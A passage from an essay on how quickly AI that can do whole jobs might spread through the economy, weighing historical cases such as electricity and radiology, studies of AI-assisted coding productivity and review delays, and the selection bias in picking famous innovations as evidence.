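A stronger reply is that in the histories of electricity and radiology, people were adapting to a tool that did part of the work, and an AI that can do a whole job would need much less adaptation. For example, slow human review may limit how much AI-written code companies can use, but an AI that could do everything a programmer does would also review the code. A new company could also start with AI workers and have no old habits to change. The history of electricity gives this reply some support, since new industries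 did not have to wait for old factories to wear out.

The reply is weaker where the delay isn't caused by people's habits. A trial that has to follow patients for three years takes three years, however clever the researchers are. Medicare's payment rule would also apply to an AI that could do everything a radiologist does, until someone changed it. So AI that can do whole jobs might spread very fast in programming and much more slowly in medicine.

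AI research may face the fewest obstacles to adopting AI, because the people who build the tools also use them. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Zvi takes METR's study of Anthropic to mean that no observed bottleneck would stop progress there from accelerating further. But METR says much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations, and OpenAI says people are still central to its research.

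Outside the AI companies, adoption of AI has grown much faster than the results from it. A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* summarises, found that developers with AI produced 30% more code but no significant increase in finished software. The average time to review and merge a change rose from 7.0 to 10.5 days. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records from 22,000 developers showing that individuals got more done, but that review times and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster than individual output. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people that Arab News cites, only 37% said AI was contributing to their company's operating profit.

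Effects on jobs are also hard to find so far, although a few technology companies, including Snap and Block, have cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people.

Kapoor and colleagues would expect results like these, but so would someone who thinks today's AI is not good enough yet. Chen and Stratton found that AI-generated code needed substantially more corrections, so the code, as well as the reviewers, may be slowing reviews. The two views lead to different predictions only once AI can do a whole job without help. Until then, the two sides may largely agree. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), writers from both sides expected AI to have an economic impact comparable to the internet's while still failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029.

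### Cases chosen after the event

Rosenberg admits that his evidence is "anecdotal" and that he deliberately chose many of the twentieth century's most important innovations. Inventions chosen this way all succeeded, and most found uses that nobody had planned. A forecaster looking at a new invention doesn't know whether it will be one of them, and Rosenberg says that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. If one invention in a hundred finds an important unplanned use, historians write about that one, but a patent lawyer who always denies that there will be such a use is right about the other 99.

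The conclusion people draw from the history of a job depends on which job they choose. Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies doctors' labour markets, compares radiologists to accountants, who were expected to lose their jobs to spreadsheets in the 1990s but moved into advisory work instead. A comparison to telephone switchboard operators, whose work was taken over by automatic exchanges, would lead to the opposite conclusion. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is famous because it failed so visibly, and a correct forecast about a less glamorous job would have attracted far less attention. Case histories can therefore show that technologies sometimes change the work people expected them to replace, but not how often this happens or how many years a forecaster should add to a date.

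A single case also isn't enough to show which cause mattered most. Radiologists may have kept their jobs because hospitals ordered more scans, because reading scans was only part of the work, or because Medicare pays only when a physician does the final reading. Any one of these might have been enough. If the payment rule is the main reason, changing it could put many radiologists out of work, and Hinton's advice would then look premature rather than wrong.
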